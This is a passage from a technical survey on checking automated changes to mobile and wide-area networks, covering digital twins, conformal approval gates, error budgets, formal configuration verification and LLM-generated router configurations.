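Settings that ordinary measurements don't reveal often matter most in an emergency. If cell B overloads, its queues fill, and the buffer size starts to affect how long packets wait and how many are lost. OpenTwin estimated buffer size less accurately than any other setting. A twin that is accurate under ordinary conditions can therefore still be wrong about the first serious overload.

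Users also react to changes in the network, which a simulation with fixed demand leaves out, as does replayed traffic. López-Pérez and colleagues' model assigns each moved user the average number of blocks per user in the old cell, so it doesn't account for a change in demand or a weaker signal. OpenTwin's formula accounts for the weaker signal but not the change in demand.

Running real applications over a full protocol stack would capture more of these reactions. *Tiny-Twin* (2026) does this on ordinary processors, but supports at most 10 simultaneous users in real time.

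The twin and the live network may also calculate the same measurement differently, because the O-RAN standard for KPI reports specifies how to encode each value but lets vendors decide how to calculate it. Zhang and colleagues found that their simulator and the OpenAirInterface network had only four downlink counters in common, and two of those needed rescaling. They expect a gap between two compliant systems that no modeling can remove.

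Differences in timing can be just as misleading. A cell that alternates between 95% and 35% load every minute averages about 65% over 15 minutes, which would pass a 70% limit. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn in *A development and validation framework for AI/ML-driven rApps in open RAN* that mismatched units or reporting intervals can bias an rApp's decisions. Their framework converts all measurements to common units and intervals, and treats any mismatch as a failed test.

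### Comparing predictions with the results of real changes

Most tests of a twin's accuracy compare it with the network in its current state. Costa, Zhou and Granelli (2025), in *A Network Digital Twin of a 5G Private Network*, report that their twin closely reproduces the state and behavior of a 5G network in their laboratory. *APDT* (2025), a twin of a campus Wi-Fi network, accurately predicted the states of access points, but the researchers left the effects of automated changes to future work. Far fewer studies measure how well a twin predicts the effects of a change to the network, which is what a verifier needs to know.

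Zhang and colleagues tested their digital twin, OpenTwin, on a small scale against a real base station and one commercial 5G modem. They weakened the signal in steps, by up to 40 dB, and compared the measured throughput with the twin's prediction. At 35 dB, the connection stayed just above the required 30 Mbps, while the prediction was about 11% too low. That error would lead a verifier to refuse a safe action, which is better than approving an unsafe one. The twin's settings were less accurate than its throughput prediction, and its estimate of how much the signal had been weakened was off by 5.82 dB.

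López-Pérez and colleagues, two of whom worked at Huawei, modelled a much larger network of 657 cells in a Chinese city. They built the model from 12 days of data from April 2022 and tested it on three days in May 2023, when the operator was switching cells off to save energy. The model draws each cell's load at random from its usual range, applies the operator's shutdown rule and moves the users. It repeats this many times to produce a range of outcomes for each hour. The researchers report significant gains over the single estimate that an operator's experts would normally calculate. Because the model uses hourly averages, it is useful for planning a night's energy saving but would not show a short overload.

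The most direct comparison is *RAN-JEPA* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which used a real 5G base station with four cells and up to 500 emulated phones. One cell always stayed on, and the other three could sleep. The researchers first trained their model on 30 million records without sleep-decision labels, from 264 base stations of a commercial operator, and then on 180 days of ordinary measurements from the testbed. After that, the model learned the effects of actions from part of a 90-day set of experiments in which the researchers switched cells on and off. They chose this order because operators have plenty of ordinary measurements but few records of deliberate changes.

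They then predicted KPIs in the neighboring cells for the hour after a cell went to sleep. The table shows each method's average error relative to that of a forecast that repeats the last 15 minutes. A value below 1 means the method had a smaller average error than that forecast.

| Method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| RAN-JEPA | 0.97–1.00 |
| Learned model based on GPT-2 | 1.15–1.22 |
| Rule using the previous day's values and the planned action | 1.22–1.74 |

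The best model was barely better than assuming nothing would change, and Wu and colleagues do not claim that the difference is statistically significant. The handwritten rule was worse still, though this may be because its starting values were a day old.

A forecast of no change is useless to a verifier because it predicts the same result for every action. Its high score suggests that average error is a poor way to choose a simulated reference. Many sleep decisions probably move few users, so the rare ones that overload a neighbor barely affect the average. A better measure would be the error when a neighbor came close to its limit, or how often the reference wrongly predicted whether a policy would push a neighbor past that limit.

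Wu and colleagues also used each model to choose which cells to put to sleep, with the same decision rule and traffic. When sleeping cells added about 5.5 percentage points to the share of time the network was congested, RAN-JEPA kept cells asleep 17.4% of the time, against 16.8% for the GPT-2 model and 8.5% for the handwritten rule. At about 7 percentage points of added congestion, the figures were 21.1%, 19.3% and 14.9%. The ranking is the same as for prediction error, but each setting had only nine runs, and the two learned models' results were close.

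## Deciding whether to approve: thresholds and error rates

The simplest way to turn a predicted KPI into a verdict is a fixed threshold. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, the neighbouring cell's predicted PRB utilization had to stay below 0.85. A threshold works well when the prediction is far from the limit, but a small prediction error near the limit can cause a false approval, which lets an unsafe action through, or a false refusal, which blocks a safe one.

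Suppose predictions of utilization are right on average, and their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With a limit of 85%, the rule gives these results:

| Predicted utilization | Verdict | Chance that the action is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | Approve | 2% |
| 80% | Approve | 16% |
| 83% | Approve | 34% |
| 87% | Refuse | 66% |
| 90% | Refuse | 84% |

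The rule approves an action predicted at 83%, which would overload the cell about a third of the time, and rejects one predicted at 87%, which would be safe about a third of the time. The operator could add a margin by approving only predictions up to 77%. The riskiest approved action would then have a 5% chance of overloading the cell, but the rule would reject an action predicted at 80%, which is safe 84% of the time.

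The right margin depends on how large the errors are, which changes with the network. If a traffic surge doubled the errors' standard deviation to 10 points, an action predicted at 77% would have a 21% chance of overloading the cell.

### A range that widens after misses

Zhang and colleagues built an approval gate for OpenTwin that sets its margin from recent errors. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a single prediction into a range. *Conformal Calibration* (Simeone, Park and Zecchin, 2025) describes the basic version. The operator takes a set of past cases with known outcomes and finds how wide the range has to be to cover, say, 90% of them. That width will also cover a new outcome at least 90% of the time, however inaccurate the model is. This guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their statistics,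 and that condition fails when the network has just changed.

OpenTwin therefore uses an adaptive version that Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed for changing conditions. For each proposal, it works as follows:

1. A fast formula predicts the KPIs after the action.
2. The gate forms a range around the prediction. The range contains every combination of KPI values whose weighted average deviation from the prediction is at most *q* percent. This *q* is the radius.
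3. If the whole range lies inside the safe region, the gate approves the action. Otherwise it refuses, and if no other action passes, the network stays as it is.
4. The gate compares the result with the prediction and adjusts *q*.

In the experiments, the safe region required a cell load of at most 50% and an SINR above −12 dB. If load is the only KPI, a prediction of 45% with a radius of 10% gives a range from 40.5% to 49.5%, so the gate approves the policy. Monitoring more KPIs widens the range for each one, because the gate averages their deviations. With two equally weighted KPIs, the same radius allows one to deviate by 20% if the other does not deviate. The load could then reach 54%, so the gate would refuse the policy.

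The radius changes after every decision:

q(t+1) = max(0, q(t) + γ(err − α))

Here err is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range (a miss) and 0 otherwise. The error budget α is the share of outcomes the operator allows to be misses, and the step size γ controls how fast the radius changes. With α = 0.10 and γ = 1, a miss adds 0.9 points to the radius and any other outcome subtracts 0.1, so the radius has no net change when one outcome in ten is a miss.

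In this invented example, the policy generator keeps making a proposal with a predicted load of 45%:

| Step | Radius | Top of range | Verdict | Actual load | Miss? | Next radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 49.5% | Approve | 48% | No | 9.9% |
| 2 | 9.9% | 49.5% | Approve | 51% | Yes | 10.8% |
| 3 | 10.8% | 49.9% | Approve | 40% | Yes | 11.7% |
| 4 | 11.7% | 50.3% | Refuse | As predicted without the action | No | 11.6% |
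| 5 | 11.6% | 50.2% | Refuse | As predicted without the action | No | 11.5% |

Step 2 is a false approval. The miss in step 3 is harmless because the load was lower than predicted, but it widens the radius as much as an overload would. If there are no more misses, the gate keeps refusing until step 10, when the radius has shrunk to 11.1% and the top of the range falls just under 50%. A one-sided range, which counts only errors in the direction of the limit, would have avoided these refusals.

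### What the long-run bound guarantees

When the gate approves an action, its whole range lies inside the safe region, so an unsafe outcome has to be a miss. A limit on misses is therefore also a limit on false approvals. Zhang and colleagues prove that after T decisions

share of misses ≤ α + (B + γ)/(γT)

where B is the largest deviation the gate records. The proof relies on the radius having a ceiling. Once the radius reaches B, the range covers every recorded deviation and no miss is possible, so the radius can never exceed B + γ. If misses kept occurring more often than α allows, they would eventually push it past that ceiling.

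The bound requires a fixed safe region, a fixed step size and bounded deviations, but not an accurate model or a stable network. The gate also has to score the action that actually ran, using the radius it had when it made the decision. OpenTwin checks at the base station's scheduler whether the action ran, because the base station's acknowledgement doesn't prove that it did.

How soon the bound becomes useful depends on the step size. The table shows the highest share of misses the bound allows for α = 0.10 and an illustrative B of 50.

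| Decisions | γ = 1 | γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | No limit | No limit |
| 1,000 | 15.1% | No limit |
| 10,000 | 10.5% | 20.0% |
| 100,000 | 10.1% | 11.0% |

After 30 decisions with γ = 1, the formula gives a bound of 180%, which rules nothing out. At one decision a second, 100,000 decisions take about 28 hours. A larger step makes the bound useful after fewer decisions, but a single miss then widens the range a lot and can cause many false refusals.

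The bound also covers only the average over time, so misses could cluster in a single hour without violating the bound. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025), a statistics paper, warns that a satisfactory cumulative error rate can hide severe errors at particular times.

### How the gate performed

Zhang and colleagues tested the gate mostly in simulation, with an xApp that puts cells to sleep. With a budget of 0.10, 90% of outcomes should fall inside the range. The measured share was within four percentage points of that target in stable conditions, but only 84.3% when the network drifted and 85.2% when traffic was bursty. In those two cases, outcomes fell outside the range about one and a half times as often as intended.

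The researchers attribute this shortfall to the short runs, which had only 27 to 35 decisions each. In that time the radius could grow by at most 1.75 points, but it needed to grow by 3.5 to 9.6. These figures imply a step size of about 0.05, at which the radius would take 78 decisions to grow by 3.5 points even if every decision were a miss. The explanation is plausible, but an operator would face the same delay after any sudden change in the network. Adapting still helped in a test with larger errors than any seen during calibration, where the adaptive radius covered 0.878 of outcomes and a fixed one covered 0.746.

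The extra misses led to few false approvals because, at every budget, at least 69.6% of misses occurred at steps where the gate had refused the action. In longer runs with a budget of 0.05, the false-approval rate was 0.0016 in the worst drift scenario. By comparison, an xApp that approved everything violated the safe region at a rate of 0.346 without drift and 0.111 with drift.

The gate achieved this partly by refusing many safe actions. At the loosest budget, 0.30, it saved 6.12% of energy in the drift scenario, while approving everything saved 11.1%. Zhang and colleagues' comparison with an oracle covered 210 pairs of simulations with drift. At the same budget, the results were:

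| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Safe actions that the gate approved | 47.0% |
| Achievable energy saving that it kept | 40.1% |
| Approved actions that were safe | 92.3% |

No formula limits false refusals, and a gate that refused everything would satisfy the bound on false approvals.

In the test on real radio hardware, the minimum throughput was 30 Mbps and the radius was fixed at 11%, so the gate required a predicted throughput of at least 33.7 Mbps. It approved weakening the signal by 0 to 30 dB and refused 35 and 40 dB. When the researchers bypassed the gate and ran the two refused steps, throughput fell below 30 Mbps only at 40 dB, so refusing 35 dB was a false refusal.

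The range probably made no difference to any of these decisions. The twin's prediction for 35 dB was about 11% too low, which puts it at around 27 Mbps. A plain 30 Mbps threshold would have refused that step too, and presumably the 40 dB step, while approving everything the gate approved. The test shows that the whole chain can work on real radios, but not that the conformal gate is better than a threshold. It also didn't test the adaptive update, because the radius was fixed.

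### Errors per decision and errors per approval

A false-approval rate of 0.0016 means 16 false approvals per 10,000 decisions, counting refusals as well as approvals. The fraction of approved actions that are unsafe is this rate divided by the fraction of decisions that are approvals. That works out to about 0.3% if the gate approved half of the actions it checked, and 8% if it approved 2% of them.

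This is why Zhang and colleagues can report false approvals an order of magnitude below every budget from 0.05 to 0.30, even though 7.7% of approved actions were unsafe at the 0.30 budget. Approving everything under drift gives a rate of 11.1%, which isn't much higher. The two figures come from different sets of runs and may not be fully comparable, but they suggest that much of the gate's low error rate comes from approving few actions.

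*Type-Safe Decision Frameworks for Agentic 5G Control* (Kourtis and Xilouris, 2026) provides a clearer example. It tests models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as which cell a user should move to, on questions from a simulator. A gate lets a model act only when its confidence is above a threshold. The threshold is set so that wrong actions make up at most 5% of all decisions. Laya is a small model trained for these decisions, Jev is a commercial service, and AnyJev reads a general language model's preferences. In the table below, the last column is the first column of figures divided by the second.

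| Model and decision | Wrong actions, share of all decisions | Share of decisions acted on | Wrong actions, share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, choosing among 4 cells | 4.3% | 91% | 5% |
| Jev, detecting a breached service agreement | 3.7% | 78% | 5% |
| AnyJev, choosing among 4 cells | 4.2% | 29% | 14% |
| AnyJev, choosing among 64 cells | 3.7% | 7% | 53% |
| AnyJev, detecting a breached service agreement | 4.4% | 5% | 88% |

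All five cases meet the 5% budget, but in the last one the model was wrong nearly every time it acted. An operator who saw only the first column of figures would think the models were about equally reliable.

Refusals also affect OpenTwin's radius. When the gate refuses every proposed action, it scores its prediction for leaving the network alone, which is probably easier than predicting what happens when traffic moves. A long series of refusals could therefore shrink the radius just before the gate checks a harder case.

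Statisticians call this a selection effect. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that a range with 90% coverage over all cases may cover a far smaller share of the cases someone selects for action. One remedy is to calibrate the range only on selected cases. For a network gate, those would be the actions it has already approved, and a strict gate has few of them.

An error rate may not carry over to a different kind of decision either. Kourtis and Xilouris kept the network data and options the same but asked Laya for the most loaded neighbouring cell instead of the best handover target. Laya nearly always answered the old question. The gate still let it act, and 80% of all decisions ended in a wrong action. They conclude that a guarantee applies only to a particular model and type of question, so the gate needs to check the question type before relying on the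 confidence score.

### Choosing among many candidate policies

A policy generator can also get an action that exceeds the limit past a threshold by trying many proposals. Suppose 20 different actions would each push a cell's utilization to 88%, above the limit of 85%, and the prediction errors are independent with a standard deviation of 5 points. Each action has a 27% chance of being predicted to stay below 85%, so at least one will almost certainly pass. Even with the stricter 77% threshold, the chance that at least one passes is about 24%.

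Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, apply the learn-then-test method to this problem. They had 256 configurations of a learned radio scheduler and wanted one with an average packet delay of at most 10 ms for the most demanding class of users. The usual practice is to choose the configuration with the lowest measured delay. Over 100 random splits of the data, its delay exceeded 10 ms on new data in 66% of runs.

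Learn-then-test approves a configuration only if its measured delays would be very unlikely had the configuration been too slow. Because a slow configuration could pass by luck in any of the 256 tests, each test uses a significance level of 0.2/256, or about 0.0008. This keeps the probability of approving even one configuration that is too slow at or below 20%. In the experiment, the method's choices never exceeded the limit.

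The published description doesn't fully explain this difference. If every configuration has the same amount of data and the same maximum delay, the one with the lowest measured delay is always the first to pass the test. The usual practice would then pick an approved configuration whenever one existed, so learn-then-test could do much better only by approving nothing in many runs. Farzaneh and Simeone do not report how often it approved nothing.

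They also describe a looser target, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of bad configurations among the approved ones. At a rate of 20%, four out of 20 approved configurations could be bad on average. The false discovery rate is closer to the error per approval that an operator cares about, but it gives less protection to someone who then picks a favourite from the list. The stricter target's guarantee covers any choice from the list.

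Strict tests can approve too few configurations when data are scarce. Simeone and colleagues describe an adaptive version that drops poor candidates early and uses the remaining measurements on promising ones. In their scheduling example, the original method could not approve any configuration for delay targets below 7 ms, while the adaptive version could with the same amount of data. Both versions approve a configuration for use under conditions like those in the calibration data. Unlike OpenTwin's gate, neither checks the configuration's individual decisions after approval.

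Other methods start from a policy the operator already trusts. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) adopts a new policy only if a lower confidence bound shows that it improves on the existing one. In more than 2,000 trials on synthetic, non-network data, this method kept the rate of wrong adoptions at or below 5%. *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (2026) starts from control settings that are probably safe and gradually tries others that are likely, but not yet certain, to meet the operator's requirements.

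Statistical ranges can also come from historical records. Qchohi, Moysen Cortes and Zecchin (2026), in *Confounding-Valid Conformal Inference for Counterfactual KPIs in Wireless Networks*, predicted how much data would have remained queued if a base station had used a different scheduling method. The old controller had access to the number of available PRBs, but the records left this out. An existing method's ranges, meant to contain 90% of outcomes, contained about 91% when the controller's choices did not depend on the number of PRBs and only 78% when they depended entirely on it.

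The remedy adds a small experiment to the records. The simulated test combined 7,000 ordinary records with 50 in which the scheduling method was random. The 50 random records alone give valid but wide ranges. The remedy uses all the records to narrow the range, but never below a minimum width calculated from the random records. This guarantees average coverage of at least 87.5%, whatever the ordinary records leave out.

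That guarantee is an average over many possible sets of 50 records, but an operator would have only one set. In 100 repetitions for one of the two scheduling methods, coverage fell below 87.5% in 23% to 30% of cases, depending on how strongly the controller relied on the missing information. With the minimum width alone, it fell below 87.5% in 38% to 48% of cases. So an operator could follow the procedure correctly and still have a gate that misses more often than the stated rate.

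### What an error budget leaves out

An overall error rate does not show which users the errors affect. If an operator has 100 equally busy cells and 1% of all decisions are false approvals, every decision in one cell could be a false approval, with none in the other 99. Farzaneh and Simeone note that a requirement can apply to each group of users separately, or to a high percentile of delay instead of the average. Separate requirements need enough data for each group.

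Doing nothing can also cause harm. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, refusing the policy left cell A congested. OpenTwin falls back on leaving the network alone without checking whether that is safe, and its false-approval rate doesn't count any harm that follows. Kourtis and Xilouris account for this harm in their approval rule. If wrong action and wrong inaction are equally harmful, the model should act when the action is at least as likely to be right as doing nothing. If inaction is right 70% of the time, the action needs at least a 70% chance of being right. In an already overloaded cell, where inaction is right only 20% of the time, a 20% chance is enough. The rule depends on the model's stated probabilities being accurate.

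The budget also doesn't account for severity. A load of 51% for one second and the loss of an area's emergency coverage each count as one error. Kourtis and Xilouris partly address this in one experiment by halving the budget for the most critical network slices and doubling it for the least critical.

Smaller error budgets need more calibration data. The method adds one imaginary error to the calibration results as a precaution, so even *n* cases with no errors cannot support a budget below 1/(n + 1). A budget of 5% requires at least 19 cases with known outcomes, and OpenTwin's 39 calibration cases cannot support one below 2.5%. For a budget of one error in 100,000, an operator would need at least 99,999 cases, all under similar conditions. No operator could collect that many examples of switching off a cell that provides the only emergency coverage, so a fixed rule against switching off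 such a cell is more practical.

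## Formal checks of generated configurations and learned controllers

Formal checks suit fixed rules, such as never switching off an area's only emergency cell. A formal check uses mathematics to establish whether a rule holds in every case its model of the network allows, while a simulation covers only the cases someone runs. The source and destination addresses of an ordinary internet packet have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, about 18 billion billion. That is too many to test one at a time, but a program can check whole blocks of addresses at once.

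Formal checks are most mature for router configurations, the files of commands that determine how a router chooses routes and which packets it drops. Most of the evidence comes from the wide-area networks (WANs) that connect cloud companies' data centres. Routers also link base stations to the rest of a mobile network, so a bad configuration can cut off cells whose radios are working.

### From a configuration file to a verdict

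Carofiglio (2025), in *Agentic AI and NetDevOps*, a presentation for the equipment maker Cisco, describes a check that runs on a copy of the network's model. Software applies the proposed change to the copy and passes it to a tool such as Batfish, an open-source configuration analyser. The analysis has five steps:

1. **Parse.** The tool translates each router's commands, which differ between manufacturers, into one common form.
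2. **Compute the routes.** It works out which routes each router would learn from its neighbours and which it would prefer.
3. **Compute the forwarding.** It derives where each router would send each packet, and which packets the access rules would drop.
4. **Test properties.** A reachability property requires certain packets to arrive, and an isolation property requires others not to.
5. **Compare.** It lists the differences in behaviour between the new configuration and the running one.

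Suppose an operator asks a language model to keep guest Wi-Fi users away from the base stations. The guests have the addresses 10.1.5.0/24, a notation that fixes the first 24 bits and leaves 256 addresses. The base stations are in 10.9.0.0/16. The model generates two access rules, which the router tries in order:

- drop packets from 10.1.4.0/22 to 10.9.0.0/16
- let everything else through

The model has written /22 instead of /24, so the first rule covers 1,024 source addresses.

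| Source addresses | User | Packets to base stations, before | Packets to base stations, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1.4.0–10.1.4.255 | Maintenance staff | Delivered | Dropped |
| 10.1.5.0–10.1.5.255 | Guests | Delivered | Dropped, as intended |
| 10.1.6.0–10.1.6.255 | Servers that collect KPIs | Delivered | Dropped |
| 10.1.7.0–10.1.7.255 | Nobody yet | Delivered | Dropped |
| All others | Various | Delivered | Delivered |

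An engineer might test one guest device and find it blocked, then test a computer at 10.1.9.20 and find it still connected. Both tests pass, but neither covers 10.1.6.0/24. A formal check of the property "every packet from 10.1.6.0/24 to 10.9.0.0/16 arrives" compares all of those packets with the ones the configuration drops. The two sets overlap, so the check reports a counterexample, such as a packet from 10.1.6.1, and the rule that drops it.

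If nobody had written a property about the KPI servers, the comparison with the running configuration would still show that 1,024 source addresses had lost access when the operator meant to block 256. In Carofiglio's demonstration, the first version of an access rule similarly has the wrong address mask, and the second version corrects it.

The comparison has to cover behaviour as well as the text of the files. *New Evolution of Hoyan* (Yuan, Ye et al., 2025) describes a case from Alibaba Cloud, which uses the verifier Hoyan to check changes to a WAN of more than 2,000 routers. Operators planned to delete a blocking rule from two routers so that both would start using a new route. One router lacked the further rule that permitted the route. This omission had no effect while the blocking rule was in place, and a reviewer could not have found it by reading only the lines to be deleted. After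 the change, that router's traffic would have taken a detour and overloaded a link.

Link failures can expose mistakes in the same way, because packets may reach a faulty access rule only when their usual path is down. Hoyan can check whether a property still holds after any combination of up to *k* failures. These checks have found about five problems on Alibaba's network.

### Language-model errors and feedback from a verifier

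In *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?*, Mondal, Tang and colleagues (2023) tried an early version of this combination. They asked GPT-4 to translate one router's configuration from Cisco's format to that of Juniper, another manufacturer. Batfish checked the translation's syntax, and a second tool, Campion, compared its behaviour with the original's. A simple script turned each error into a sentence for GPT-4, for example that a link had a cost of 1 in the original and 0 in the translation.

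GPT-4 made eight kinds of error in its drafts and corrected six of them from this automatic feedback. The other two concerned which routes a rule applied to. For one of these, GPT-4 usually changed nothing when told that the translation was passing on extra routes, but it fixed the problem once a person told it which condition to add. Some corrections introduced new errors or brought back old ones. After about 20 automatic prompts and two from people, neither tool found a fault in the final configuration. The researchers tested only one configuration and pasted the prompts in by hand.

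The form of the feedback also mattered. In a second task, GPT-4 had to configure seven routers so that internet providers could reach a customer but not each other. When the researchers gave it a goal for the whole network and a packet that violated that goal, GPT-4 alternated between wrong strategies. It did better when they gave each router its own rule and reported errors router by router.

*An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025) also found that results depended on how information was presented to the model. In tests of GPT-4o on a small data-centre network, 46.15% of its configurations were correct when it received the relevant configuration files in their original format, and 76.92% were correct when the system first described those files in plain language. More than 61% of trials needed at least one round of correction. These percentages match 6, 10 and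 8 out of 13, so the test may have been very small.

Work from 2026 studies larger networks. In *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026) generate faulty configurations and use formal verification to score a model's repairs. They conclude that reliable automation needs repeated rounds of repair guided by a verifier. *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (2026) reports that even state-of-the-art models fail to repair large, complex networks and often add new errors. It therefore lets the model call a verifier during repair to check a change's effects across the network before deployment. *NetConfArena* (2026) tests models on emulated networks and finds that they have trouble both following the specification and writing commands.

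A verifier's feedback can only correct departures from a specification, and language models now write some specifications too. In *LLM-Based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (2025), GPT-4 generates a routing or access rule from a user's request, then separately generates a specification from the same request. Batfish checks that the two match. If GPT-4 misreads the request the same way both times, the wrong rule will pass. The system partly compensates by showing the user examples where different readings of the request give different results, and the user chooses the intended reading.

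### Conflicts between a new policy and existing ones

A new policy can be correct on its own terms and still contradict one already in force. Zhang, Hu and Gu (2026), in *NetInspector*, tested whether language models notice. Their benchmark has 2,224 synthetic samples on campus, company and wide-area networks, 437 of which contain a conflict. There are six kinds:

- one policy allows what another forbids
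- a policy for one device contradicts a policy for its group
- two policies use different names for the same service
- two policies route the same traffic through incompatible equipment
- conflicting policies overlap in time
- bandwidth promises exceed a link's capacity

In a first round of tests, language models, whether prompted or given extra training, missed 32% to 58% of conflicts. The model that missed the fewest also wrongly flagged 47% of harmless pairs. Zhang, Hu and Gu attribute the misses to a lack of facts about the network. For instance, a model cannot apply a ban on student dormitories to a particular computer without the information that the computer is in a dormitory.

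The NetInspector system gives the model six tools to look up such facts, including group membership, the path between two devices and bandwidth limits. The model must make at least one lookup before it gives a verdict. The table compares NetInspector with a simple prompt.

| Model | Missed conflicts, simple prompt | Missed conflicts, NetInspector | False alarms, simple prompt | False alarms, NetInspector |
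|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 172 | 19 | 57 | 29 |
| GPT-5 mini | 133 | 53 | 5 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 146 | 66 | 11 | 56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 131 | 84 | 83 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 72 | 116 | 573 | 83 |

The best model missed 4.3% of the conflicts and the worst missed 26.5%. All five models are small or inexpensive, so a stronger one might do better. The paper's text gives a miss rate of about 3%, lower than any in this table. Its figures for earlier methods are also hard to reconcile. A random forest, a conventional classifier made of many decision trees, missed only 6% of conflicts in one test. In a later comparison, the earlier methods, including the system built on that classifier, missed 35% to 48%. Unlike NetInspector's, the classifier's accuracy fell sharply when the requests mentioned unfamiliar services.

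The lookups are exact, but a language model still produces the verdict, so NetInspector does not prove anything. It also compares policies only in pairs. If three policies each reserve 40 Mbps on a 100 Mbps link, every pairwise check would pass even though the three together exceed the link's capacity.

To save time, NetInspector skips pairs of policies that name no device, group or service in common, which removes about 90% of the comparisons. But this shortcut could miss a conflict like one of the paper's examples, in which two flows have different endpoints but their paths meet. Even with the shortcut, checking a new policy against 100 existing ones took between 22 and 107 seconds, which is acceptable for a configuration change but much too slow for an xApp.

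Some of the benchmark's definitions are questionable too. Under NetInspector's instructions, a guaranteed minimum and a maximum for the same group conflict if they add up to the link's capacity or more. A minimum of 40 Mbps and a maximum of 60 Mbps would therefore conflict on a 50 Mbps link, although the group could use 45 Mbps without breaking either limit. A system can score well on this benchmark by applying a rule an operator would not want.

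### Missing properties and wrong device models

Hoyan has been in use since 2018, so it shows how properties and models work in a real network. It handles hundreds of automatic requests a week and tens of manual ones. Yuan and colleagues report that the share of Alibaba's network incidents caused by misconfiguration has fallen from 56% to 5%, and they credit Hoyan with part of the improvement. The size of Hoyan's effect is uncertain because the company also rebuilt much of its WAN during the several years compared, and the share could have fallen because other kinds of incident became more common.

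Checking reachability is not enough for most of Alibaba's changes. Nine of the 12 types of change that Hoyan supports need other properties checked, such as "traffic on path A moves to path B" or "no link is overloaded". In one case, operators wanted to send traffic for a list of IPv6 addresses through a different internet provider. Hoyan confirmed that the routes on the list would change as planned, but its traffic simulation showed that the links to the new provider would overload. The operators had used a command meant for IPv4 addresses. On routers from the manufacturer involved, that command matches every IPv6 address, so far more traffic would have moved than they intended.

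This change would have passed a reachability test, because every packet still had a route. Batfish does not model traffic, as Carofiglio notes, so it could not have predicted the overload. A verifier needs a separate estimate of load, like the simulated references used for radio networks.

In another case, an operator correctly described what a change should do but left out the requirement that everything else stay the same. Hoyan verified the change, which then altered other routes in the live network and had to be undone. Hoyan now adds this requirement by default. Tools can also help engineers by showing what each part of a configuration must do to meet the specification. In *Explainable Network Verification via Localized Subspecification*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compute this for individual lines, and their system took 25 minutes on simulated data-centre networks with up to 1,280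 routers.

A formal check can give the wrong verdict, even with a complete set of properties, if its model of a router is wrong. Hoyan once predicted that a router would split traffic between two equally good routes, but the real router used only one. That router's manufacturer sets the cost of certain routes to zero, unlike the manufacturers of Alibaba's other routers. Yuan and colleagues list 16 such differences between manufacturers. They found them by comparing Hoyan's predictions daily with measurements from the live network, so the formal check depends on regular testing.

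In the same comparison, data caused more trouble than router models. Over six months, 54% of the problems that made Hoyan inaccurate came from missing routes, an outdated network map and wrong traffic volumes, and 6% came from differences between manufacturers.

### CrossCheck and wrong inputs

Many WANs have a central controller that calculates routes from two inputs, a map of the working links and a table of how much traffic needs to go where. In *CrossCheck*, Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied the reports on every major outage at one large cloud WAN from 2019 to 2024. The most common cause, behind more than a third of the outages, was an input that did not match the network.

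In one outage, updated software stopped waiting for every router to report its links, so its map lacked about a third of the network's capacity. The controller found the best routes for that map but could not fit all the traffic, so it held some back. The simple checks in place only tested whether the map or any region in it was empty. Krentsel and colleagues point out that tools like Batfish verify a network's behaviour for given inputs without checking whether those inputs are accurate. Proving that this controller's routes were correct for its map would therefore not have prevented the outage.

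CrossCheck uses the fact that traffic does not vanish inside a network. The traffic sent from one end of a link should arrive at the other. If a router takes in 200 units of traffic and sends out 120 over all but one of its outgoing links, the last link should carry 80. CrossCheck first uses these relationships to correct faulty counters, by taking a vote among several estimates of each link's load.

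CrossCheck then tests the traffic table. It uses the routers' forwarding entries to calculate the load the table implies on each link, and compares this with the corrected measurement. A wrong entry in the table causes mismatches along a whole path, while a broken counter causes them around one router. On the network in the study, a link passed if the two figures differed by no more than about 5.6%, and the table passed if more than 71.4% of links did. CrossCheck set both limits from two weeks of normal operation.

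CrossCheck then ran for four weeks beside the live controller but could not stop it. It raised no false alarms and detected the one known error, a bug that doubled all the traffic figures in a copy of the database and that people took most of three days to notice. One incident is too few to estimate a detection rate, so the researchers also simulated errors. CrossCheck detected every case in which at least 5% of total traffic was missing from the table, and 74% of cases in which 2% to 3% was missing. It raised no false alarms even when up to 30% of counters wrongly read zero.

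Each check takes about 10 seconds, which suits a controller that acts every few minutes. The idea would be harder to apply to some radio KPIs. Two routers measure the same traffic at opposite ends of a link, but SINR has no second measurement that must equal the first.

### Proofs about a neural network

A learned controller's behaviour depends on numerical weights, often thousands of them, rather than on commands that can be parsed, so a verifier has to analyse the calculation that uses those weights. Soundrarajan and colleagues name three ways to do this. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) and mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) use solvers, which search a range of inputs for one that violates a stated property. If the solver establishes that no such input exists, it has proved the property for the whole range. Reachability analysis, which here does not concern packets, calculates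 a set that contains every output the controller can produce from a given range of inputs.

Take an invented controller with a single neural unit:

share of users moved from A to B = 0.5 × max(0, a − b)

where *a* and *b* are the PRB utilizations of cells A and B. The operator wants to prove that the controller never moves more than 10% of users when *b* is at least 0.80. The unit has two cases. If *a* is at most *b*, it outputs zero and nobody moves. Otherwise the share is 0.5 × (a − b), which is largest when *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.80. That gives 0.5 × 0.20 = 10%, so the property holds for every possible pair of loads. If the operator wanted the same guarantee from *b* = 0.70 upwards, the solver would return a counterexample, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.70, where the controller moves 15%.

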